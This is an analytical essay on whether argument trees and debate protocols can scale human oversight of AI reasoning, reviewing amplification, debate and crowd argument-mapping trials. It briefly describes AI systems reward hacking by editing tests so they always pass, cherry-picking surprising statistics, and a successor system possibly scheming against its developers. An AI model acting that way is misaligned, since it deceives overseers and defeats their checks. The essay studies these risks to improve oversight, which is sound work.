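# Can structured argument trees scale human oversight of AI reasoning?

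## Argument trees and the oversight problem they are meant to solve

An argument tree sets out a claim and the reasons for and against it. The root claim, at the top, is the statement whose truth is in question. Sub-claims below it support or oppose it, and each can have its own supporting and opposing sub-claims. An argument map is a tree of this kind, or a looser network, that people draw or display so that others can read and extend it.

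Companies, universities and schools use argument maps to organise discussions. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed using a similar structure to supervise AI systems whose reasoning is too long or difficult for a person to evaluate as a whole. The system's answer becomes the root claim, and people judge the argument for it in pieces small enough to check.

### From issue maps to Kialo

Software for mapping arguments is older than the web. De Liddo and Buckingham Shum (2013), in *Improving online deliberation with argument network visualization*, trace it to early hypertext systems. One common scheme, the issue-based information system (IBIS), has four kinds of entry, which Mark Klein (2007) lists in *The MIT Collaboratorium*. An issue is a question to answer, such as how to make personal transport more energy-efficient. An idea is a possible answer, such as hybrid cars. Pros and cons are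 arguments for or against an idea or another argument. Most groups used such schemes in a meeting room, where one facilitator typed up the map while everyone else talked. The few online attempts without a facilitator had about ten people working on a task.

Klein wanted the same discipline for crowds. On an ordinary web forum it is hard to tell whether somebody has already made a point, so people keep posting the same ideas, and nobody can see which parts of the problem the group has neglected. Contributors to his system, the Collaboratorium (later the Deliberatorium), split their contributions into single points and attach each one where it belongs on a shared map. A point should appear only once. Anyone who disagrees with it adds a counter-argument and leaves the original wording alone. Moderators check the form of a post and leave the community to judge its merits, as Klein explains on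 the Management Innovation eXchange website, where he also describes a trial with 220 students in Naples. The scheme has since grown, and *The Medium is the Message* (Klein, 2025) lists questions, answers, criteria for a good answer, arguments, and ratings of all of these.

Kialo, a debating website with a version for schools, has a simpler format. Kialo Edu's *Features to make your job easier* describes a central thesis with pro and con claims below it, each of which can have its own pros and cons. *GraphNLI* (2022), a study of software that predicts whether one claim supports or attacks another, used a January 2020 snapshot of 1,560 Kialo discussions. The median discussion had 68 arguments and the mean was 204, so a minority of very large trees contained much of the argument data. Every claim below the thesis is attached to exactly one other claim, so a fact that bears on two branches has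 to go under one of them or appear twice, whereas a network map can link it to both.

These maps collect votes and ratings, but readers draw their own conclusions. In a scenario Klein wrote to explain his design, a visitor reads the pros and cons of fertilising the ocean with iron, compares them with those for planting trees, and casts her vote. The proposals for supervising AI need a stricter link between the arguments and the conclusion.

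### How verdicts on sub-claims become a verdict on the root

An aggregation rule turns verdicts on sub-claims into a verdict on the claim above them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI debate, requires that all parties agree on the rule at the start and that correct answers to the sub-claims always produce the correct answer to the claim above.

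Take the root claim "this bridge is safe to reopen to lorries", with five sub-claims:

1. The steel has no cracks.
2. The foundations have not moved.
3. The bearings work.
4. The deck repairs meet the standard.
5. The bridge stayed within its limits in the load test.

An inspector accepts the first four and rejects the fifth. If all must hold, the root claim fails. If a majority must hold, it passes by four to one. Requiring all five is obviously better for a bridge, but the right rule depends on the subject. Li and colleagues give an example where a majority makes more sense. A researcher claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and each sub-claim is that a particular published paper is correct and supports it. The claim would still stand if one paper disagreed with the rest.

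Inspectors are rarely certain, though. Suppose this one thinks each of the five sub-claims is 90% likely to be true, and that the chances are independent. The probability that all five are true is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An inspector who marks each sub-claim "true" and then applies "all must hold" will declare the bridge safe, despite a 41% chance that at least one sub-claim is false. The probability that all the sub-claims are true falls to 35% with ten of them and 12% with twenty. Under the majority rule, only three of the original five need to be true, and the probability of that is 99%.

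Those figures assume that the five judgements are independent. If all five relied on one instrument that might be faulty, so that they were right or wrong together, the chance that all five hold would be 90%, and so would the chance that a majority hold. Overlooking a shared source of error therefore makes a chain of necessary steps look weaker than it is, and a body of corroborating evidence look stronger. The second mistake is more worrying for AI oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of ten research papers by the same AI system, each with evidence that the system's successor is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). If all ten rest on one unexamined assumption, they can all be wrong together, and a reader who counts them as separate evidence will be far too confident. Human reviewers who share the same blind spots create the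 same problem.

The choice of rule also affects a decomposition's sensitivity, meaning how easily errors in a few sub-claims overturn the verdict on the claim above them. A decomposition with low sensitivity is called stable. Under "all must hold", one wrongly accepted sub-claim is enough to overturn the verdict. Under the majority rule, it takes three errors if the inspector has accepted all five sub-claims, but only one if the inspector has accepted three.

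### The oversight problem

Scalable oversight refers both to the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people could not evaluate unaided and to the methods meant to address it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

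The oversight problem arises first in training. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks to the system. There are others they cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. On the hardest tasks, people cannot reliably tell a good answer from a bad one, even after hearing an explanation. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) puts economic policy and the security of large computer networks in this last group. Developers who cannot measure what they want tend to reward something related that they can measure. The system may then learn to score well without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. Li and colleagues mention coding systems that edited the tests so that they would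 always pass. They also imagine an AI agent that carries out a social science project, computes hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and reports the most surprising one in a paper that could look sound.

The volume of AI output is a separate difficulty. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 2016 definition of scalable oversight as making good use of limited human attention. They think attention will run out first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and that volume could overwhelm reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for an expert to understand. The proposals below are still research, and the paper notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

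### Two proposals that rely on trees

Decomposition means splitting a question or claim into smaller ones whose answers together settle it. *Factored Cognition*, a project of the research organisation Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a hard question, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the two levels contain 10,100 helpers, most of whom don't know the original question. Ought uses "factored cognition" to mean reasoning that people or machines carry out in many small, mostly independent pieces.

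Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, turns the thought experiment into a training method. A person receives a question and picks a useful sub-question, which a copy of the AI system answers. After several such rounds, the person answers the original question, and developers train the system to produce that answer directly. The system's answers are random at first, so it learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the system learns those too. A second model learns to imitate the person's choices, to save human time.

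The person here builds the tree, or at least decides how each question splits, but sees only one question, a handful of sub-questions and their answers. Each round of training involves only one level of splitting, and no complete tree is left at the end for anyone to inspect, so confidence in the lower levels depends on earlier rounds having gone well. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and the system learned almost as quickly as one that trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split the questions, so, as they acknowledge, the result gives no evidence on whether people can decompose real questions.

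In debate, the AI systems break the problem into parts. In the version proposed by Irving and colleagues, two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints about beaches, seasons and prices. The judge sees only one path through this tree, chosen by the debaters.

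Reading so little is enough only if each debater has the ability and the incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point. Debate relies on Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. Complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to solve and to check, offers some support for the hypothesis under idealised conditions.

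Later protocols divide the work differently. Under cross-examination, one debater writes out an entire argument and the other points to one step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to show how little of a transcript a judge needs to inspect. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob either picks one to pursue or objects that the split is too sensitive to small errors. If he proves the objection, he wins immediately. Otherwise, Alice splits the chosen sub-claim in turn, and after a fixed number of levels the judge rules on the remaining sub-claim.

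Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits Michael and colleagues with introducing this baseline in 2023. The adviser may be arguing for a wrong answer, and there is no opponent to point that out.

The choice between amplification and debate depends partly on who can find the right sub-question. Irving and colleagues argue that debate has an advantage because it can still work when finding one takes more than human skill. The drawback is that the AI systems then control which parts of the argument the judge sees.

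### What the evidence has to settle

The first issue is whether structure leads people to sound conclusions or merely locks in the initial framing, meaning the choice, wording and order of a tree's branches. Klein argues that a map puts competing answers side by side, exposes gaps such as an answer with no arguments, and lets people criticise each argument separately. This is plausible, but a map doesn't reveal questions that nobody thought to ask. Suppose the bridge hangs from cables and the inspector's list omits them. All five sub-claims can be true and the inspector can judge each one correctly, yet the bridge can still be unsafe, and no rule for combining the judgements can make up for the missing branch. Li and colleagues' guarantees cover splits in which correct sub-answers do settle the question, and they assume that human judgement can easily verify this. In a free-form debate, the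 opponent could bring up the cables, which is an advantage over a tree with one author, provided the judge sees why cables matter.

Early branches may also attract later contributions. Klein wrote on the Management Innovation eXchange that people often attach new posts beneath ones they have just written, edited, rated or viewed. This observation is informal, and it fits equally well with a group working productively through a sensible outline.

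The second issue is whether any benefit remains when an AI system more capable than the reader writes the claims. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives several reasons for doubt. Training on human approval favours work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. AI systems also make mistakes unlike human ones, and reviewers do not know to look for them. Splitting a vague question often produces sub-questions that are also vague and on which experts disagree. Decomposition still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how far this holds for AI safety research. Irving and colleagues raised a related worry in 2018 about a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. The judge might approve every step but lose track of the overall argument.

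A judge can over-trust AI reasoning, accepting it when it is wrong, or under-trust it, rejecting it when it is right. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists as an open problem whether people who use AI help to rate AI work tend to ignore that help or follow it uncritically. A protocol that made judges more suspicious of everything would reduce over-trust but increase under-trust, so experiments need to include correct arguments as well as flawed ones.

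To test these methods, researchers need questions that the judge cannot answer but someone else can, so that they can score the verdicts. Bowman and colleagues proposed tasks at which human specialists succeed while unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that people can also play the debaters when AI systems cannot yet carry out a protocol. Both are reasonable stand-ins, but a judge who lacks a specialist's knowledge may have an easier task than one who faces a system that reasons better than any specialist.

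## Field trials of crowds building shared argument maps

Few researchers have tested argument maps on large crowds outside the laboratory. The best-documented trials used Mark Klein's Deliberatorium, and he helped to run them. In 2024 Klein disclosed that he is chief scientist at HiveWise, a small company commercialising an earlier version of the software, and owns shares in it. Independent replications would therefore be especially useful.

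### How the Deliberatorium and Kialo work

In 2012, supporters of the Italian Democratic Party discussed which electoral law Italy should adopt. On a Deliberatorium map, this is a question. A user can add an answer, such as a proportional system with open lists, and other users can attach arguments for or against it. In later versions, they can also add criteria, such as letting voters choose their own representatives. Users rate every kind of entry: how much a question or criterion matters, how good an answer is and how convincing an argument is. The site shows the ratings but not who gave them, so people can feel more comfortable giving a weak post a low rating.

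Someone who thinks open lists give voters more choice but also encourage vote-buying has to check that neither point is already on the map, then post them separately as a pro and a con. In the moderated trials, only moderators could see a new post at first. They certified it if it made one point, had the right label and was in the right place, and everyone could then read, edit, discuss and rate it. Otherwise, they left a comment explaining how to fix it. Instructions from MIT, where Klein works, also allowed moderators to move posts and delete clearly inappropriate ones. Moderators did not judge content, so a false statement that met the three criteria would be certified.

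Kialo uses a simpler pro-and-con tree, so the electoral question would have to become a thesis, such as "Italy should adopt open lists". Writers submit claims, and a team of moderators decides which to accept, then edits and rearranges the debate as it grows. *Managing conflict in online debate communities*, a study based on ten months of participant observation, found that Kialo's moderators take positions on the topics they moderate, which is a common source of conflict between them. Some of these conflicts distract moderators from their work or discourage people from using the site. Readers are also at risk, because a moderator can weaken a claim by rewording or moving it, without rejecting it. The order of the claims may also matter, and researchers have tested this separately.

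### The biofuels map in Naples

The first large trial of Klein's system took place at the University of Naples, where master's students in information engineering spent three weeks discussing what use Italy should make of biofuels. Published accounts differ on the trial's size. Iandoli and Klein (2008), in *Supporting Collaborative Deliberation Using a Large-Scale Argumentation System*, reported a community of 220 members. Klein's account on the Management Innovation eXchange also gives 220 students, with nearly 2,000 posts. However, Gurkan, Iandoli and colleagues (2010), in *Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation*, reported 160 members and around 5,000 posts. The figures may differ because some counts include inactive students, or comments as well as map entries.

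Gurkan and colleagues believed the map was the largest single online argument map anyone had built. They found that the students explored the topic quickly and comprehensively. According to Klein, subject experts also thought the map remarkably comprehensive and well organised. About two-thirds of posts had the correct structure at the start and about 85% by the end. Most errors were simple, such as labelling an argument as an idea.

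Klein was encouraged that two part-time moderators could support so many authors, whereas Gurkan and colleagues emphasised that the map needed substantial moderation. They also found that rating posts encouraged students to explore the map and improved its content. But considerable discussion happened outside the map, possibly because its format left no room for ordinary conversation. Some of the reasoning behind the map may therefore have taken place elsewhere.

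The Naples trial shows that a large group can build an organised map in a few weeks. It had no comparison group, so it can't show that a forum would have done worse. The participants were also engineering students, who are probably better than most people at following a formal scheme.

Klein also contrasts two discussions at the chipmaker Intel. A forum on organisational health attracted 1,000 posts from 300 people. Analysts spent over 160 hours summarising them, and many of the ideas in the summary were the analysts' own. In a later discussion on the Deliberatorium, 73 contributors mapped the case for giving users more access to computing tools and data, and one moderator managed it with little effort. The discussions differed in topic and number of participants, so the comparison is weak evidence of the software's effect.

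### The Italian Democratic Party trial

The 2012 trial compared the map with a forum. Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015), part of an online collection of case studies on public participation, describes the design. The party was interested in online discussion partly because a rival, the Five Star Movement, had recruited supporters online. The researchers recruited 640 people through an online community of party supporters and randomly divided them into four groups of 160 with similar demographics. Two groups used a forum and two used the Deliberatorium, which had a similar interface. The discussion lasted three weeks, followed by a week of voting on electoral laws.

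Of the 640 people who enrolled, 373 logged on at least once and 194 posted something. Those who posted were 30% of those who enrolled and about half of those who logged on, a high rate for an online discussion. The controversial topic, the media coverage and the project's novelty may have contributed.

In their preliminary report, *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation*, Klein, Spada and Calabretta said they believed this was the first systematic comparison of large-scale argument mapping with a conventional forum. Further analyses followed, including *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018) and *Reply structure and participation in online conversations enabled by argumentation platforms* (Quinto, 2020). Klein, Spada and Paulson later wrote up the trial as a case study. The results favour the forum on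 some measures and the map on others.

| Measure | Forum | Map | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 290 | 78 | Participedia |
| Arguments per idea | Less than half the map's figure | More than twice the forum's figure | Participedia |
| Redundant ideas | More | Fewer | Quinto |
| Ease of use | More intuitive and fluid | Less intuitive and fluid | Klein and colleagues |
| Perceived quality of collaboration | Better | Worse | Iandoli and colleagues |
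| Viewing and rating of others' posts | Less | More | Iandoli and colleagues |
| Self-referential arguments | More | Fewer | Iandoli and colleagues |
| Moderators' time | 3 hours | 42 hours | Participedia |

The forum probably produced a wider range of ideas than the map. People on forums repeat each other, so its 290 ideas may include repeats, but about 73% of them would have to be repeats for the forum to have no more distinct ideas than the map. Map users had to find the right place for an idea and get a moderator to certify it, which may have put some of them off. Others may have seen several answers already in place and decided to argue about those.

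A format that produces fewer ideas could weaken oversight by leaving more branches missing, like the cables in the bridge example. The researchers concluded that mapping might not suit small groups that are mainly brainstorming. They thought it better suited to groups of hundreds, where ideas come easily but sustained argument is rare. Michael Harris, an Intel employee, suggested on the Management Innovation eXchange that people could contribute before seeing anyone else's posts. Klein doubted that online groups suffer much from the conformity seen in meetings, but agreed that Harris's suggestion could probably only help.

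The map's advantage in arguments per idea is also ambiguous. It could mean that people examined each proposal more thoroughly, or just that there were fewer proposals to share the arguments. For example, if the forum had 580 arguments and the map had 390, the forum would have two arguments per idea and the map five, even though forum users had made more arguments in total.

The accounts disagree about whether people were more active on the map or the forum. *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms* concluded that the format did not significantly change how active people were or how many stayed. Iandoli and colleagues found more activity on the forum. Klein and colleagues reported similar engagement in both conditions, but more interactions on the map. These findings may be compatible if forum users wrote more and map users did more reading and rating.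 Participedia reports far more ratings on the map, and suggests that a post with only one point is easier to rate. Activity can be measured in so many ways that some measures would probably favour each format by chance.

Quinto's analysis of who replied to whom is more informative. In the forum, highly central speakers dominated the replies. On the map, more people connected subgroups that would otherwise have had little contact. If a map makes a discussion depend less on a few prominent people, that is a benefit that post counts would not measure.

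All these comparisons have only two groups per condition. People in a discussion influence one another, and one prolific or quarrelsome member can change how everyone else behaves, so the trial is closer to a comparison of two discussions with two others than to an experiment on 640 independent people.

The participants were also unusual. Their average age was 48, two-thirds were men, and 58% had studied beyond high school, compared with 33% of Italians. Random assignment should keep these traits from biasing the comparison between map and forum much, but the results may not carry over to other crowds. All the participants supported the same party. Klein and colleagues found a more respectful tone on the map, but Participedia points out that people with opposing politics might not be so respectful.

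### What the moderators' work cost

The moderators were graduate students who already knew argument mapping. They corrected simple mistakes themselves, such as a con labeled "pro", and wrote to the author when a post needed more work. They did most of their 42 hours of work in the first week, so Participedia suggests that the workload would drop once users had learned the format. That is plausible for a fixed group, but a public site where new users keep arriving would need to keep teaching them.

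After the trial, the researchers spent another 160 hours converting the forum discussion into a map so that they could compare the arguments. Participedia includes this time in the forum's workload, which brings it to 163 hours, compared with 42 for the map. The comparison is fair if the organisers want a map at the end. If they only want to read the discussion, the forum took far less time. But very large forums do create a lot of work. Klein's example is Google, which asked the public for charitable projects to fund and received 150,000 ideas. The company recruited 3,000 employees to sort them and fell nine months behind schedule.

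Contributors have to search the map before posting, which takes longer as the map grows. Klein once tried software that suggested where a post belonged, but switched it off because its suggestions weren't good enough. By 2024, Klein thought software could find most duplicates using text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a passage as numbers.

Automation could make maps much easier to maintain, and an AI system that writes its own argument tree may need no help with the format. But the moderators in the party trial were told not to engage with the content of posts, so their 42 hours went into organizing the map. The trial therefore doesn't show how long people would take to check whether the map's claims were true, which is the time that matters most for AI oversight.

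### Does structure make people more civil?

Klein later tested whether people write fewer toxic posts on a map than on a forum, counting a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive others away. He recruited unpaid volunteers through advertisements on Facebook and other social media. He describes the experiment as a randomised trial, with over 400 people in each of two groups matched as far as possible on age, gender and country. For two weeks, both groups discussed the same eight *New York Times* articles, on subjects such as parents who hesitate to vaccinate their children and the conflict between India and Pakistan. There were no moderators, but the Deliberatorium prompted users to choose the right kind of entry and keep to one thought, and over 80% of participants followed the scheme correctly. Some of the moderators' work in earlier trials may therefore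 have been unnecessary.

Google's Perspective software scored each post from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The forum's 915 posts averaged 0.19 and the map's 812 posts averaged 0.14. Posts scoring above 0.3 were twice as common on the forum as on the map. Both groups were fairly polite, and their averages differed by only about a third of a standard deviation. Klein reports a p-value below 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ from a t-test, which assumes that the posts are independent. Many were presumably replies to each other or written by the same person, so the true uncertainty is greater.

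Klein attributes the difference to competition for attention on forums, where new posts bury old ones and extreme language is one way to get noticed. On a map, every point stays next to the others on the same topic, so people gain more by making a convincing argument. The trial is consistent with this, but the format could have lowered the scores in simpler ways. Someone who has to write a single pro or con has less room for insults and asides. The software also misses subtler hostility. In a shorter version of the paper, Klein notes that a sarcastic remark about a "quote unquote expert" scored only 4 out of 100, while sympathy for someone who had been called a "big fat jerk" scored 76. The scores would therefore fall even if the map only led people to replace open insults with sarcasm.

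Self-selection after assignment could also account for some of the difference. Participants could leave whenever they liked, and the software could only score people who posted. If short-tempered people were more likely to give up on the map, its average score would fall even though nobody had become more polite. The people who answered the advertisements were also not typical of the public (their average age was 51.5), but this affects both conditions and should not by itself create a gap between them.

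The map had 103 fewer posts than the forum. By a rough calculation, if short-tempered users had written those missing posts, with an average toxicity of about 0.6, the map's average would have risen to 0.19, the same as the forum's. This is an extreme case, and the reported spread of the forum's scores is slightly too small to fit it, although rounding leaves some doubt. A smaller effect of this kind could easily explain part of the gap in toxicity. To rule it out, researchers would need to know who dropped out of each condition and how those people wrote elsewhere.

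Morrell, Spada and Smith (2022), in *The Effects of Argument Visualization Platforms and Empathy Induction on Emotions*, tested the Deliberatorium and Pol.is, a platform that groups users by their responses to short comments, in a randomised field experiment with more than 1,500 people discussing online news. Neither platform significantly reduced the negative feelings that participants reported. Morrell and colleagues thought this was probably because people found the platforms unfamiliar and frustrating. The University of Westminster's *Scholio* page describes the project that included this experiment. Klein's toxicity data may come from the same project, since he used the same software for the same kind of discussion and thanks Spada for contributing. If so, people wrote more politely on the map but didn't feel any better about the experience.

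### What the trials measured, and what they say about convergence

None of these trials could test whether a map leads people to the right answer, because nobody knew the right answers. Whether Italy should use biofuels or adopt a particular electoral law depends on values as well as facts, and the newspaper articles had no single question to settle. The researchers measured how much people wrote, how they wrote it and what they thought of the experience. All of these could improve while the group's conclusions got worse. A polite group can agree on something false, and supporters of one party may give higher ratings to arguments the party already likes. The experts' praise for the Naples map is closer to a measure of quality, but they were judging how well it covered the topic, and a thorough map can still contain errors.

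The trials suggest that hundreds of people can produce a shared account of what they disagree about, with less repetition than on a forum. They provide much less evidence about whether people's opinions converge. The party supporters voted on electoral laws at the end, but a single vote can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, they could compare how widely the votes were spread in the map and forum groups, but Participedia doesn't break the votes down by group. It reports Klein's view that the Deliberatorium does not necessarily lead to more decisions.

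Even if the map groups had agreed more, it would be unclear whether good arguments had persuaded people or everyone had started from the same few early branches and looked little further. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by giving several groups the same question but different opening branches. If the groups then reached different conclusions, the opening branches would be a likely cause. Even a conclusion that every group reached could be wrong, which is why controlled tests use questions with known answers.

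## Controlled tests of whether structure makes groups more accurate

Several controlled tests of group reasoning came from CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation), a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA funded four university teams to build software to help groups of analysts produce better-reasoned reports. It set target effect sizes of 0.25 for the first phase, 0.5 for the second and 1.0 for the third. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary.

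Three of the systems imposed different amounts of structure. SWARM gave users a mostly free workspace, TRACE offered flexible support, and BARD led groups through six steps to build a network of probabilities. IARPA's testers planned to compare all four systems with a common control group. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that so many of the largely unpaid volunteers dropped out that the testers stopped early, without any statistically useful data. The main published results for SWARM and BARD therefore come from the teams that built them.

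### SWARM and TRACE: light and flexible structure

SWARM users see the problem on one side of the screen, a chat on the other, and a shared space for drafting reports in the middle. They work under animal names such as "quokka46" so that they can criticise each other more freely. *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams* (Wright, 2020) describes a design that puts few constraints on users and does not tie them to one analytical technique. Under the group's main discipline, which its designers call contending analyses, team members write and refine several rival reports, then select the best as their joint answer (the blog Eight to Late, 2020). Tim van Gelder, one of the project's leaders, told the trade publication GCN (2017) that the approach requires ongoing disagreement and does not aim mainly at consensus.

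The SWARM team's evaluation, *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports the analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods. The SWARM reports scored higher, with an effect size of 1.37. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve with the same spread, the average SWARM report would score higher than about 91% of the others.

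This is a large effect, but it's hard to say what caused it because SWARM combines teamwork, anonymity, rival drafts, ratings and new software. Korb and colleagues say that intelligence analysts typically work alone, so some of the gain may have come just from working in groups. According to Wright, IARPA chose only SWARM to continue into the second phase, but this doesn't show which of its features worked.

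The evaluation also measured how well the analysts reasoned, as distinct from whether they were right. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) tested how closely the two are related. Teams of 5 to 21 people on SWARM answered 17 problems, including logic puzzles, probability questions and working out where a photograph was taken. They wrote 279 explanations of their answers, averaging 162 words. Other people then read two explanations for the same problem and chose the better-reasoned one.

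When one answer was more accurate than the other, novices chose the explanation for the more accurate answer 62% of the time. Experts, who had taught or researched logic and critical thinking, did so 74% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so good reasoning and accuracy tend to go together. However, the raters could see the original problem, and some may have solved it themselves and picked the explanation that matched their answer. If so, these figures overstate how well the quality of an argument indicates whether its conclusion is accurate.

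The same teams could have provided a direct test of structure. In half of them, members worked alone for 24 hours before sharing their answers and trying to reach consensus, while members of the other half could talk from the start. Marcoci and colleagues had planned to compare the two procedures but left the comparison out of the paper, which was about how to measure reasoning.

TRACE's designers did vary the structure, comparing people who reasoned unaided, people who used a technique with a fixed order of steps, and people who used TRACE's more flexible process. The flexible process led to the highest-quality reasoning. This suggests that a fixed sequence can hinder reasoning, although the two techniques differed in more than the order of their steps. Like the SWARM evaluation, the experiment measured the quality of reasoning, not accuracy.

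### BARD: a network of probabilities

BARD imposes much more structure. Groups build a Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Users enter how likely each thing is, given its causes, and the software calculates how new evidence should change the other probabilities.

Korb and colleagues give an example that people find surprisingly difficult. Suppose that either rain or a sprinkler will make a lawn wet. On a typical day, there is a 30% chance of rain and, independently, a 20% chance that someone runs the sprinkler. The chance of a wet lawn is therefore 44% (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), so seeing one raises the probability that the sprinkler ran from 20% to 45% (0.2 ÷ 0.44). If you then learn that it rained, the rain fully explains the wet lawn, and the probability for the sprinkler should fall back to 20%. An argument tree can record this by attaching "it rained" as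 an objection to the evidence from the wet lawn, but readers still have to work out how far to lower their estimate, which a Bayesian network would calculate for them.

Groups using BARD first study the problem, then choose the variables, draw the arrows between them, enter the probabilities, test the network on particular scenarios and write a report. At each step, members must publish their own attempt before they can see anyone else's. This rule comes from the Delphi method, in which anonymous participants answer, see other people's answers and then revise their own. *BARD* (2020), a technical description of the system, argues that anonymity and moderation help prevent groups from following opinionated members instead of knowledgeable ones.

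In the main experiment, Korb and colleagues randomly assigned 256 people to two conditions. In one, 198 people worked in 25 teams of six to nine and used BARD. In the other, 58 people worked alone with Google's office software, a general guide to good reasoning, and training in how to calculate probabilities on paper. Over five weeks, participants worked on three problems, and markers gave them points for correct answers and for specific observations that justified them.

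On average, the BARD teams earned 41% of the available points and the individuals earned 17%. The effect sizes for the three problems were 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4. The researchers preregistered their plan, and the markers did not know which condition a report came from. BARD reports had a distinctive layout, so the researchers also disguised 30 reports to look as if they came from the other condition. The disguises made no detectable difference to the marks.

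### How much of the gain came from BARD's structure?

The main weakness is that BARD users worked in teams and the control participants worked alone. On average, about five members of each team took part each week. If scores followed a bell curve, the best of five people's separate reports would score about 1.2 standard deviations above average. A team could therefore achieve much of the smallest effect, 1.4, just by recognising its best report. Real teams would not always pick correctly, but a BARD facilitator could choose the best report or combine several. If the facilitator submitted nothing, the software usually chose the report members had rated highest.

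Korb and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test groups using ordinary software. They think it highly unlikely that such groups would have beaten the BARD teams on these problems. They may well be right, but it would be more useful to know how much such groups would have narrowed the gap.

*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* reports an earlier experiment that compared individuals using a version of BARD without teamwork with individuals who received only generic training. Korb and colleagues put the effect at 0.8, or 1.4 when counting only answers to explicit questions and not written justifications. The software seems to have made people more accurate even without a group. In another experiment, people improved their networks after seeing networks that supposedly came from their teammates. The researchers had selected those networks beforehand, so real teammates might have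 been less helpful.

The two main BARD experiments also show that the setting matters, and motivation may matter about as much as the software. The experiments shared two of their three problems, although the later one split these into parts. Individuals using BARD in the earlier experiment earned 48% of the points, while teams in the later one earned 41%. Control participants, who did not use BARD, earned 32% in the earlier experiment and 17% in the later one. That 15-point difference is almost as large as BARD's 16-point benefit for individuals. Korb and colleagues suggest that the earlier participants may have done better because they were more able, worked in a laboratory and could earn substantial bonuses for good performance.

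The problems also suited BARD. Its developers wrote them, chose difficulties that Bayesian networks handle well, and wrote the marking schemes. BARD's report template reminded users to include things that people often leave out, which may have helped them earn points for justification. These reminders are a legitimate benefit of the system, but they don't require a Bayesian network.

Most importantly for argument trees, the problems stated all the necessary probabilities. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which combines numbers correctly but can't check whether they are the right ones. One problem required participants to combine two pieces of evidence that might share a source of error. BARD teams did much better than individuals on this problem too, but the problem description included how the evidence was related, which somebody in a real investigation would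 have to notice first.

### Crowds that argued before answering

Two experiments with much less structure give a better idea of what argument itself contributes. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to decide whether each of several sentences supported the conclusion that a person had lived in a particular place. The rules were tricky. For example, workers could infer that a national official lived in her country, but not that a city official lived in her city.

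Workers first answered alone. Cicero then paired people who disagreed and let them argue in a chat window, after which they could change their answers. Another group used a version of MicroTalk, an earlier system, which showed workers one pre-written argument for the opposing answer. Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points with the chat and by 6.8 points with the pre-written argument. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the samples were small, with three batches of 9, 16 and 13 people using the chat and 12 people using the other system.

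Workers who were right must have persuaded their partners more often than workers who were wrong did. Averaging cannot explain the gain, because Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of individual workers. They also report that combining votes without any argument levels off at about 65% accuracy on similar questions, because most people get the hardest ones wrong. People giving way to each other at random cannot explain the gain either. The questions had only two possible answers, so exactly one person in each disagreeing pair was right. If each pair had tossed a coin to decide whose answer to adopt, average accuracy would have stayed the same.

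This is encouraging for debate, which relies on truth having an advantage. But the workers with wrong answers had made honest mistakes and had little reason to defend an answer once they saw its flaw. Those with right answers may also have been more confident, which would help them even if their arguments were no better. After reading the transcripts, the researchers attributed 79% of changed answers to a persuasive argument and 18% to someone learning the rules of the task.

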